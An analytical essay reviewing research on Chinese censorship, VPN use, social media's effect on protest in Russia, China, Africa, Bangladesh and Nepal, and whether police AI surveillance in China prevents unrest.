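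King and colleagues concluded that the censors aimed to stop people from acting together, and that even harsh criticism of leaders did not make deletion more likely. But their method could not detect posts that software blocked before publication, or posts that people were too afraid to write. The posts about protests might also have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

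*Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) addressed some of these problems with an experiment. The researchers' assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 Chinese sites and wrote 1,200 posts, according to PDEL, a research lab at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of post each account would submit, so differences between users could not explain the results. They also set up their own social media site in China and hired Chinese firms to supply the usual censorship software, to see how it worked. Sites routinely published criticism of leaders and policies, but were much more likely to censor posts about collective action, whichever side the writer took.

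The experiment is strong evidence about ordinary users' posts in the early 2010s, but it doesn't show that criticism is generally safe. Rights lawyers and journalists went to prison for things they had written, and the party may well treat a famous critic as a possible organiser. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts King and colleagues' explanation with research by Tai, who found that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both can be true, since officials may worry about legitimacy when they instruct newspapers and about crowds when they censor users' posts. Most of the data also predate Xi's tightening of media controls, and censors may tolerate less criticism now. By tolerating some of it, rulers could learn from online complaints what their local officials were doing.

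### Students who did not look

The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether blocking was the main reason Chinese people did not read foreign news. In late 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, one of them among the most selective and liberal in the country. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to get past the Great Firewall. Of the other 1,476, they gave about two-thirds, chosen at random, a fast VPN that was free for 18 months, to see whether access would change what they read.

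Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they only sent them a newsletter about blocked websites and how their reporting differed from the domestic media's. For another two months, the students could also earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. Another group received the encouragement without the VPN, so the researchers could check whether the newsletters alone changed anyone's views.

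Only 55 per cent of the students who got just the VPN ever activated it. The researchers gave a hundred students a free video-streaming account at the same time, and 86 per cent of them activated it within a week. Students who actively used the VPN spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mostly on Google, YouTube, social media and entertainment, and fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

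Telling students about foreign newspapers made almost no difference to what they read, but paying them did. While the quizzes were running, those who had activated the VPN spent 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and read more in weeks when it covered events that the Chinese media had left out. The gain over the unencouraged students, averaged over everyone with a VPN, was only 3.4 minutes a week, but even paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's website. When the free VPN expired, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

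Fear does not seem to explain the earlier lack of interest. A payment of $2.50 would probably not persuade someone who was afraid of the police. Although the students knew that the VPN service recorded their browsing, 77 per cent of the men used it at least once to visit pornographic sites, which are illegal in China. Chen and Yang think the main reason was that students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Students who read it came to value it more and to trust Chinese outlets less. Chen and Yang could not rule out that students kept reading it partly out of habit.

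The reading also changed their opinions. The encouraged students' trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than other students' on a scale from 0 to 10. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, nearly a percentage point less than the others did. Their forecasts were not always better. They overestimated American growth by more than the other students did, and were slightly too pessimistic about Chinese shares. Among the other students, 21 per cent planned to go to graduate school abroad, and the encouraged students were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan this. But they were no more likely to report taking part in protests or voting in local elections.

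Students' knowledge of censored news spread slowly. When a student knew about a censored event from foreign news, a roommate's chance of knowing about it rose by about 12 percentage points. Chen and Yang used these figures to simulate giving every student a free VPN. The share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, leaked documents on the offshore wealth of politicians and their families, would rise by only 3 percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, the share would reach 98 per cent.

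The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, which is hard to believe. The sample is also unusual. At the more selective university, 22 per cent of the recruits already had a VPN, compared with about 3 per cent at the other, so the experiment may have left out the students most eager for foreign news. Nearly a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. The result was still discouraging for American programmes that supply tools against censorship, and Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

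### The day Instagram disappeared

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, one of the few big foreign social networks still open to people on the mainland. Most users there shared and viewed photos on it for entertainment. Roberts and another political scientist, William Hobbs, used the block to study what people do when they lose something they are used to.

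Hobbs and Roberts collected about 419,000 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted from there after China blocked Instagram must have been using a VPN or something similar, so the researchers could count the people who got past the block. The block stopped nearly half of the users in their sample, with the daily number falling from 6,368 to 3,376. The researchers estimate very roughly that the 53 per cent who carried on represented between 8 and 16 million people across the country.

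Many of them had not used a VPN before. On 28 September an app called VPN Express ranked 1,229th among iPhone downloads in China, and a day later it was sixth. A VPN opens every blocked site, and some of the new users explored other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose to more than six times their usual number. The protests do not explain this increase well, because they had begun three days earlier without one, and Twitter use in Hong Kong itself did not rise.

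The newcomers were mostly looking for entertainment. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed belonged to artists, entertainers or athletes. At first they tweeted about Hong Kong's politics less than established users did, but by their second day the difference had almost gone. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia received about 160,000 extra views on the day of the block, with large increases for pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and about Chinese leaders. Hobbs and Roberts could not tell which of these readers were in mainland China. But people who had used VPNs for years would probably have read about the crackdown already, so the pattern suggests that the extra views came from new VPN users.

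Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. Interest in Instagram did not grow after the block. Its most active users got VPNs to keep using it, and the VPNs also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. Roberts told the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for avoiding censorship, that these people could have downloaded a VPN at any time but did so only when they lost Instagram.

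Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect mainly when a block is sudden, no Chinese service can replace the lost one, and people are unlikely to be punished for using a VPN. Gradual friction avoids the first condition, as Google's slow decline in China did. The government can also change the other two. VPN users began reporting more trouble within two months of the Instagram block, and in January 2015 officials reportedly upgraded the Great Firewall. Nobody outside the government knows whether the upgrade was a response to the new VPN users.

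The effect still lasted for some people. Among the Twitter users who discussed Liu Xiaobo when he died in custody in July 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the Instagram block as in a normal week. Total sign-ups had risen by more than that, so the average newcomer was less political than other users, but there were many of them.

Scale partly explains the apparent conflict between this and the Beijing experiment, in which students with a free VPN ignored foreign news. If 1 per cent of people become interested in politics, that is 80,000 out of 8 million, but only about three of the 313 students who got only a VPN. The two studies also measured different things. Chen and Yang could see how long students spent on Twitter and Facebook but not what they read there, so some students may have come across political news while looking for something else, as the Instagram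 users did.

In both cases, people with easy access to Chinese alternatives rarely looked for banned political information, but a small push led some of them to do so. In Beijing the push was money, and in the case of Instagram it was losing a service they were used to. The party's control of information therefore depends partly on keeping people satisfied with what they already have online. It is weakest in an emergency, when officials want to block a service at once and can't wait for its users to leave gradually.

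### Whether censorship keeps the party in power

The party clearly thinks it needs censorship, but none of these researchers measured its effect on the party's survival. King and colleagues showed which posts worried the censors. They could not show whether those posts, left uncensored, would have led to protests, or whether the police could have handled them. Hobbs and Roberts counted downloads, page views and tweets. Chen and Yang came closest because they measured political attitudes, but the students in their study responded to what they read mainly by planning to leave the country. If critical graduates emigrate, the party loses talent but also some of its most likely opponents.

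An experiment on fewer than 1,500 students cannot show what would happen if the whole country could read the same news at once. If silent critics could see on an open internet how many others agreed with them, a modest change in private opinion might have large public effects. The government would also respond, perhaps with more police or more generous spending, as local officials did when exports fell. No country similar to China has an uncensored internet, so no direct comparison is possible.

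Foreign media can even make an authoritarian government more popular. Chen and Yang cite research by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who found that East Germans became more supportive of their government when they could watch West German television. Kern and Hainmueller argued that people watched it mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear. The East German government fell in 1989 anyway, after Moscow made clear that it would not send troops to save it.

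## What social media gave to protesters and to rulers

The Beijing students who read foreign news trusted their government less, but they did not protest more. Private discontent rarely threatens a government by itself, because someone who protests alone will probably achieve nothing and may go to prison. Protesting in a crowd of 100,000 is safer and more likely to achieve something, but people need to know when and where others will turn out. Social media made that much easier to find out. It also showed governments who was angry and where, so the same posts can lead to both more protest and better surveillance.

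### How much protest the networks caused

Places where many people use social media also tend to be larger, younger and richer, which also affects protest. Governments influence how fast networks grow, and a ruler who expects to control the internet has less reason to hold it back. Economists have therefore looked for chance events that gave some places more access to social media than others.

Chance helped determine which Russian cities took up VKontakte (VK) early. Pavel Durov launched VK, which became the country's largest social network, in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He first invited students there to join, and they brought in friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years got an early start, and they still had more VK users in 2011. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov,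 Makarin and Petrova, 2020) uses the number of students each city sent in those years as an instrumental variable for VK use, holding constant the numbers sent a few years earlier and later.

In December 2011 fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections set off protests that few people had expected. A study of 625 cities found that a 10 per cent increase in users of the social network VK raised the chance of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

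*Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) corrects an error in the original study. The researchers had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, so two of their control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, were also wrong. The correct distances were almost perfectly correlated with each other, and when both were included, the instrument hardly predicted VK use. Replacing them with driving distances solved the problem. The new estimates are about 4.3 percentage points for the chance of a protest, with a 95 per cent range from 1.6 to 11.6, and about 18 per cent for the number of protesters.

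Changing a method after it has failed is a reason for some caution. But other reasonable ways of measuring distance gave similar results, and cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests whichever measure the researchers used. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the simple correlation between VK use and protest is about an eighth the size of the estimated effect.

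VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to find one another, rather than turning people against the government. Cities with more VK users gave pro-government candidates slightly more votes, if anything, and political posts on the network were on average neutral or favourable to the authorities. In almost every city that had a protest, activists opened VK groups to organise it. VK's effect on protests was stronger in larger cities, where word of mouth is less useful. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud widely on both.

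*Social media and protest participation* (2023), a chapter with the same title as the original article, warns that the protests took the Russian government by surprise, and that a government that expects this effect can counteract it. The government did adapt. Durov left the company and the country in 2014, saying that he had refused to give the security service data on Ukrainian protesters, and VK passed to owners close to the Kremlin.

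Basic mobile phones can have a similar effect. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and followed phone coverage and protests in each from 1998 to 2012. To separate the effect of phones from other causes, they used the fact that coverage spread more slowly in areas with frequent lightning, because storms damage the equipment. When a country's economic growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per head rose between 8 and 23 per cent more in squares with full coverage than in squares with none. Phones made no difference in good times, and because African economies mostly grew during those years, they had no effect on average.

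Manacorda and Tesei also found in surveys that when the share of fellow citizens who protested rose by 10 percentage points, a person became about 6.5 points more likely to join in. People with phones seemed to respond more strongly. Manacorda and Tesei cite a study by Davide Cantoni and colleagues that found the opposite in Hong Kong, where people were less inclined to protest when they expected others to go, presumably because they could leave it to them.

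Faster mobile internet also changed what people thought of their governments. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of 3G, the mobile networks that made it practical to use the web on a phone, across 2,232 regions from 2008 to 2017. Like Manacorda and Tesei, they also used data on lightning. On average, approval of the government fell as 3G access grew. Approval fell more where governments censored newspapers and television, but did not fall where they censored the internet.

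The main reason seems to be that people learned about real corruption. After revelations such as the Panama Papers, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G made governments more popular in the few countries with the least corruption.

These results do not necessarily contradict the Russian ones, because the two studies made different comparisons. Enikolopov and colleagues held general internet access constant and measured the additional effect of one social network, while Guriev and colleagues measured the overall effect of the arrival of fast mobile internet. The 3G study also gives some support to the Chinese party's belief that it needs censorship, a belief that the research on China alone could not test. But people in heavily censored countries may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they disapprove of the government,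 which would look the same in a survey as effective censorship.

### Why more protest need not bring democracy

These studies measured protests, votes and opinions, but a country can have more protests without becoming more democratic. A government can settle a complaint by paying unpaid wages or cancelling a chemical plant, and keep all its power. It can also use force. In Belarus in 2020, the messaging app Telegram helped bring enormous crowds onto the streets after a fraudulent presidential election. The police stayed loyal to Alexander Lukashenko, and V-Dem now ranks Belarus below China on democracy.

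A crowd that gathers in a few days may bring down a ruler but have no leaders who can negotiate for it and no party ready to contest an election. Egyptians who had organised partly on Facebook forced out Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, but in July 2013 the army removed his elected successor. In Taiwan and South Korea, opposition politicians had spent years building organisations that could negotiate and contest elections before the ruling party gave way.

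Easier communication also helps people who do not want more democracy. Guriev and colleagues found that as 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties that opposed the political establishment gained them, while the rest of the opposition gained nothing. Enikolopov and colleagues add that social media can make hate crimes easier to organise.

### What rulers have trouble finding out

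Authoritarian rulers need to know who is unhappy, but people who fear punishment keep their complaints to themselves. Officials also hide bad news, because their superiors may blame them for it. During the Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong began in 1958 to industrialise China quickly, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

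The more harshly a ruler punishes complaint, the less of it he hears. The public will be about as quiet whether he is popular or close to facing a revolt. He could find out which is true from free newspapers and competitive elections, but they would also give his opponents a way to remove him.

China's leaders looked for safer sources of information, including local protests. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) explain in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* that a protest is believable because people sacrifice something to take part. The central government can learn from it where a policy has failed or an official has behaved badly. As long as the protest stays small and local, it poses little danger to the party.

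Social media gave rulers much more information for less effort. People write posts mainly for each other, so they may say things they would never put in a petition. In an earlier article, *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), Qin and colleagues argue that posts are especially useful for watching local governments, because local politicians control the local press and the reports sent to Beijing, while national politicians regulate the platforms.

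### What Weibo told the government

The Chinese government blocked Twitter and Facebook after deadly riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in July 2009. Sina Weibo, a Chinese service that combined features of both, opened the next month and had more than 500 million registered users by the end of 2012. Qin and colleagues obtained 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, which they estimate was nearly everything users published there.

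Qin and colleagues had expected to find very little about protests. They found more than 2.5 million posts that contained words connected with protest, though only about a third of the posts they checked by hand were about an actual protest. King and colleagues had shown that censors worked hardest on this subject, but the censors evidently left a great deal of it online. Qin and colleagues believe the government did this deliberately, since it had the tools to remove much more.

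In one study of Chinese social media, a simple and cheap method could have predicted most of the protests and strikes examined a day in advance. Posts about corruption also helped to predict which politicians would later face charges, up to a year before the first legal action. This may be partly because the posts themselves led to the charges. For example, users published photographs of officials wearing Rolex watches, and investigations and dismissals followed.

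The researchers made their predictions after the event, but officials were already using posts in this way. In spring 2013, people in Chengdu called on Weibo for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a plant that would make paraxylene, an industrial chemical. The city government saw the posts, declared that weekend working days and ordered students to attend school. Only a few hundred people demonstrated. In Kunming, a protest against a similar plant on the same day drew more than 10,000.

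Officials do not always get that much warning. Around midnight on 29 March 2014, internet users noticed that somebody had changed paraxylene's hazard rating from "low" to "high" in Baidu's online encyclopedia. The next morning hundreds of people gathered in Maoming, a southern city where the authorities planned a large paraxylene plant. Tens of thousands joined them before the police broke up the crowd with tear gas and batons.

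A government can also respond to complaints by dealing with their cause. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found in *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution* that Chinese regulators made more effort to control pollution when citizens complained about it on social media. People got cleaner surroundings but no power to replace the officials responsible, and they have less reason to want that power when the party fixes such problems.

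### How Weibo spread protest

The posts that informed the government also informed people in other cities. To measure the effect, Qin and colleagues needed to know how closely each pair of cities was connected on Weibo. They counted how often users in one city reposted messages from the other on subjects unrelated to protests or strikes. They then calculated each city's exposure to protests elsewhere:

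exposure of city i on day t = Σ fᵢⱼ × yⱼ, added up over all other cities j

Here fᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from city j to city i, and yⱼ is the number of protests in city j during the previous two days. A city has high exposure when people have recently protested in cities whose posts its residents often read.

Connected cities may resemble each other in ways that cause protests in both at once. Two manufacturing centres, for instance, can lose the same foreign customers. The researchers so measured how far protests had spread between the same pairs of cities before Weibo existed, and subtracted this from the spread afterwards. They had to assume that without Weibo the difference in spread between closely and loosely connected cities would have stayed the same.

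Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of a protest somewhere else within two days by 34 per cent of its average level. For strikes the figure was 21 per cent. A protest had a stronger effect on protests about the same kind of grievance than on others, but the others were far more numerous, so most of the spread was from one kind of grievance to another. In January 2013 a worker in Guangzhou who was owed wages set off a bomb he was wearing, killing one person. The news spread quickly on Weibo, and over the next two days workers in Shanghai protested about labour rules, residents of Shenzhen about a polluting factory and villagers in Shanwei about land. Nobody has shown that the first event caused the others, but sequences like this became more common.

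Weibo also made it more likely that many cities would protest at once. Just before it launched, the largest wave of protests in a single week had reached cities with about 4 per cent of China's population. Qin and colleagues estimate that by 2013 the largest wave would have reached 6 per cent without Weibo and nearly 15 per cent with it.

Some of the apparent increase could come from better reporting, since Weibo helped outsiders hear about protests they would once have missed. The researchers took their data on protests from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster in Washington, and most of their data on strikes from China Labour Bulletin, which also searched social media. They tested whether better reporting explained their results and found that it did not.

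Weibo had this effect even though it carried almost no practical instructions. In Russia, people used VK to arrange where and when to meet, but in China the party's censors deleted posts of that kind and tried to keep the complaints. Most of the remaining posts described the cause of a protest and expressed anger about it. These posts were apparently enough to spread protest, perhaps because people who saw others protesting thought they could get away with it too, or because they shared the anger. Qin and colleagues conclude that a ruler cannot collect complaints from the public without accepting some risk that protest will spread.

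The party accepted less of that risk after 2013, when it tightened its control of the media further. It had not faced a national movement. People in dozens of cities might protest in the same week, but they were mostly demanding unpaid wages, land or cleaner air from local authorities and employers. The leadership probably also learned less under tighter control, as it had when its older consultation channels were obstructed.

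### More repression, and two governments that fell

Governments elsewhere have also increased their control. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) count 91 countries with above-average digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021. Digital repression here covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation.

The count is hard to interpret. If the 2021 average is the dividing line for both years, five more countries have crossed it. If each year has its own average, the number above it depends on how the scores are distributed, so it can rise even if no country becomes more repressive. The average score is better evidence, and it rose from 0.12 to 0.16. Scores also rose in countries that had been among the least repressive, such as the United States and Italy.

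Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big part of the reason the scores rose, because it lets security forces search far more material and has become cheap enough for poorer governments. That is plausible, but wars, coups and elected leaders who turned against their critics could also have raised the scores, and the averages cannot separate these causes.

They also point to Bangladesh and Nepal, where young people with smartphones organised against corruption and favouritism and forced their leaders from office. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government shut down the internet for several days in July 2024, during student protests over government jobs. The protests grew after the police killed demonstrators. The army was unwilling to enforce a curfew against the crowds, and on 5 August Hasina fled to India.

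Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, in early September 2025. Many young people were already angry about politicians' children displaying their wealth online. Police shot protesters on 8 September, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. China's block of Instagram had also suddenly taken away a service that people used every day, but most Chinese users had other platforms that their government already controlled. Nepal's block cut off much of ordinary online life and gave people who had never protested a reason to start.

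Unlike China, Nepal held competitive elections and Bangladesh still had opposition parties, although Hasina had jailed many of their members. Protesters in both countries could remove a leader and demand a fair election under a constitution that already provided for one, whereas Chinese protesters would first have to win the right to hold such an election.

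## Whether AI surveillance prevents protest

In Bangladesh and Nepal, the authorities tried to stop protesters after large crowds had formed. Police in China prefer to identify likely protesters beforehand, and over the past decade they have bought a lot of AI to help them do this. The most detailed study of its effects finds that it prevented some unrest. But people in China still protest, and the main independent count recorded far more protests in 2025 than in 2024.

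### What AI adds to cameras and files

Governments kept files on their citizens long before computers, but watching people takes a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people in a country of 16 million and used well over 100,000 informers, but could follow only a minority closely. Cameras alone do not solve this problem, because somebody has to watch the footage. A city with 100,000 cameras records 2.4 million hours of video a day. If one officer could watch ten screens for an eight-hour shift, the city would need 30,000 officers a day, and they would not recognise most of the faces.

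Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for photographs on file, and reports the closest match. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a contract that a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang signed in August 2018. The system had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

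Computers can also combine records that separate offices used to keep. In China an identity card number links a person to a phone, train tickets and hotel stays, so once software has identified a face, the police can look up those records. They can then rank people by how closely their records fit a pattern they consider dangerous, and visit those at the top of the list. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an analysis by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes AI as a layer on top of older tools, such as internet filters and fingerprint databases, that adds speed, scale and the ability to adjust the controls as results come in.

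The most intensive documented case is Xinjiang, where the authorities used facial recognition, phone tracking and risk scores against the Uyghurs. A police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected much of the information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the app that officers used with it. The app directed them to people who avoided their own front door, seldom spoke to their neighbours or used an unusual amount of electricity. Many of its rules were simple, such as that an officer should investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner.

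According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

Uyghurs have hardly been able to protest openly since then, but nobody can say how much of this is due to AI, because the government was also interning people on a huge scale, building checkpoints and hiring tens of thousands of extra police.

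Police elsewhere in China also depend on people who know the residents. Cities divide their neighbourhoods into small areas called grids and give each one a grid worker, who reports disputes and other signs of trouble. According to AsiaNews (2026), many projects since early 2025 have aimed to feed local reports into AI models that would anticipate unrest. Such models have little data unless grid workers notice problems and record them. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* reports that the leadership is still strengthening this human side of the system, which suggests that it does not expect cameras and software to be enough.

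### Unrest, police purchases and the weather

The economist David Yang, who had helped to run the experiment with Beijing students, also co-wrote "AI-tocracy". The paper's data on unrest came from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. The data covered 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands, and threats, such as threats to boycott. Threats were the most common kind, and only about a quarter were protests.

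The researchers then collected 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese government bodies signed between 2013 and 2019, and matched them with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of new jobs to desk staff. They would have had little reason to change their hiring if they had bought the software only to impress their superiors.

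This pattern makes it hard to find out whether the software works. If police buy it where they expect trouble, places with more facial recognition may have more protests even if it prevents many of them. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police cannot control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a city can affect whether people there protest too. The researchers started with 18 weather measures, from rainfall to visibility, and a record of whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. They then used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on days of unrest elsewhere.

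They then tested whether the weather mattered less in prefectures where police already had more AI. Without the optional controls, their equation is:

unrestᵢₜ = β₁ Aᵢₜ₋₁ + β₂ Wᵢₜ + β₃ (Wᵢₜ × Aᵢₜ₋₁) + μₜ + δᵢ + uᵢₜ

Here i is a prefecture and t a quarter. The last three terms do the same work as in the equation for income and democracy, removing whatever affected all prefectures at once and whatever stayed the same in each. The others are:

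- Aᵢₜ₋₁ is the stock of facial recognition that the prefecture's police had bought by the end of the previous quarter
- Wᵢₜ is the amount of unrest that the weather would lead one to expect, and β₂ measures how much unrest actually follows
- β₃ measures how far police AI changes that effect, and is negative if AI weakens it

Beraja and colleagues estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23, with all quantities in standard deviations. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. A large combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect of weather on unrest by more than half, but cameras without the software did not reduce it.

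Only the weather is random in this design. Police chose where to buy AI, and the prefectures that bought most may have been richer, better run or more harshly policed. If good government explained the result, AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks should also have been associated with less unrest, but the estimated effect of those purchases was small and statistically insignificant. The result hardly changed when the researchers controlled for police hiring, and they found no similar effect for past unrest or for local leaders' chances of promotion.

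These checks make it likely that police AI itself prevented some unrest, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error of β₃ is 0.12, so the data are consistent with a reduction anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The gap between police AI and other AI could also be partly due to chance.

The reliance on news reports is a more serious weakness. If police who bought facial recognition also became better at keeping reporters away, recorded unrest would fall even if real unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and that their counts are close to those of Radio Free Asia. They also found similar results when they examined protests, demands and threats separately, which censors would probably treat differently. These checks are reassuring but not conclusive, because the party was tightening its control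 of the press throughout those years. In Wukan in 2016, for example, the police stopped both the protest and the reporting.

The estimate also compares prefectures with one another, so it cannot show whether China as a whole had less protest. The comparison would exaggerate AI's effect if some protesters moved from closely watched cities to other cities, and understate it if news of the cameras frightened people everywhere. The estimate covers only the kind of unrest that bad weather can prevent. Someone who stays at home because of a thunderstorm may also stay at home because of a camera, but someone who has lost her savings may protest despite both. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

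### How repression helped the AI industry

Clinton had argued that a government that refused political freedom would lose innovation. Many economists agreed, because inventors have less reason to invest where the ruler can take their property, and rulers may fear the changes that new technology brings. China's treatment of Jack Ma shows the risk to owners. But authoritarian governments very much want facial recognition, and Beraja and colleagues tested what happened to the companies that supplied it.

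The study covered companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture that had just had more unrest than usual. Over the next two years, such a company registered about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Before the contract, the company's output had not been growing unusually fast.

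Some of this gain might come from the connections a company needs to win any government contract. The researchers therefore compared police contractors with companies whose first contract, also won after unrest, came from a body such as a hospital or public bank. The police contractors still produced 4 to 10 more products, depending on the method, although one of the lower estimates was not statistically significant.

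Police contracts give AI companies money and data. A company that uses police video to improve its software can use the improvements in a product for supermarkets. The better software then helps the police, who buy more of it after protests. A government that needs AI companies also has a reason to protect their property, which reduces the risk that usually discourages inventors under authoritarian rule.

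This loop contradicts Clinton's claim that innovation and political empowerment "inevitably" go together, since here a government that wants to prevent political activity is paying for the innovation. It does not show that political freedom is useless to inventors in general, because facial recognition is unusually valuable to police and most of the new products were probably modest improvements. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other facial recognition companies lost business or talent to the contract winners, but could not tell whether other fields did. They point to Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany as earlier cases of advanced technology under undemocratic governments. Both governments later fell, so sponsoring advanced technology does not guarantee that a ruler stays in power.

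### Why people kept protesting

Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor has counted protests and other acts of dissent in China since June 2022. It draws on news reports, civil society organisations and Chinese social media, which it searches with the help of software. *China Dissent Monitor 2025* reports 5,343 events that year, 44 per cent more than in 2024. Carrozza and colleagues, one of whom leads the Monitor's research, cite the rising numbers as evidence that surveillance has achieved less than people expected. They also cite the White Paper protests of 2022 against pandemic restrictions, in which people openly criticised the national leadership.

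The number of recorded dissent events was falling by the time their assessment appeared in June 2026. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) counted 846 in the second quarter, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. According to 吳 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the Monitor counted 948 in the third quarter, still a third fewer than a year earlier.

Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. On 12 February the government ordered platforms to remove or hide posts that provoke "negative feelings", and the Monitor estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. This explanation is believable, but it makes the earlier rise harder to interpret, because more posts, or better software for finding them, could have raised the count. Both the Monitor and "AI-tocracy" can count only the unrest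 that somebody managed to report.

Even if protests did rise, AI may have prevented many others. Suppose economic trouble would have caused 100 protests in one year and 160 in the next, and surveillance stopped a quarter of them each year. An observer would count 75 and then 120, an increase of 60 per cent, although surveillance had stopped 25 protests in the first year and 40 in the second. "AI-tocracy" estimates how many protests surveillance prevented, while the Monitor counts those that took place. They also cover different periods, since the data in "AI-tocracy" end in 2020.

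People have had more to protest about. Property developers ran out of money before finishing flats that families had already paid for. The Monitor's data also show protests over land seizures and forced moves rising about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36 per cent of recorded protests, workers 24 per cent and rural residents 18 per cent.

The police may not want to prevent every protest, since the party learns from small local ones and they can often be settled with money. But the party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership, according to the British government's *Country policy and information note* (2026). AI could therefore help keep protests small and separate without greatly reducing their number.

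Facial recognition is also more useful against people the police have a reason to look for than against strangers who gather within hours. In June 2026, animal rights activists in Chongqing found evidence that a local man had adopted cats and dogs to torture and kill them. Dozens of people went to his building. When the police detained some of them, more residents came in defiance, and crowds gathered for four days until the police cleared them. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 large protests since 2024 that began with harm to a single person or, in this case, to animals. Ranking people by risk would not have helped the police much in Chongqing, because many who came probably had no record of protest. Cameras could still have helped the police identify them afterwards, which might deter them from protesting again.

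Carrozza and colleagues suggest that surveillance may even cause protest, because people who know the government is watching them may trust it less. They cite research showing that people with less trust are more likely to protest. But that finding does not show that surveillance has reduced trust in China. People who fear crime may welcome cameras.

### Selling surveillance abroad

China's AI companies also sell to other governments. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by the companies in their data. Companies whose first contract came from a security agency after local unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those that first worked for another public body in similar conditions. The researchers describe this as a tripling of the likelihood. The estimate rests on few cases, since only about 1 per cent of companies with such security contracts exported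 at all, and it gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries. The data do not show whether the buyers had fewer protests afterwards.

Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI may help weaker states more than it helps China. The party had neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations long before it had facial recognition, so the software added to a system that already worked. A government without such a network could not have built one quickly, but it can now buy some of the parts as a finished package. Interested governments include Myanmar's military rulers and the elected governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. Once a government has connected the cameras to its national identity database, even more democratic successors will find the system hard to remove.

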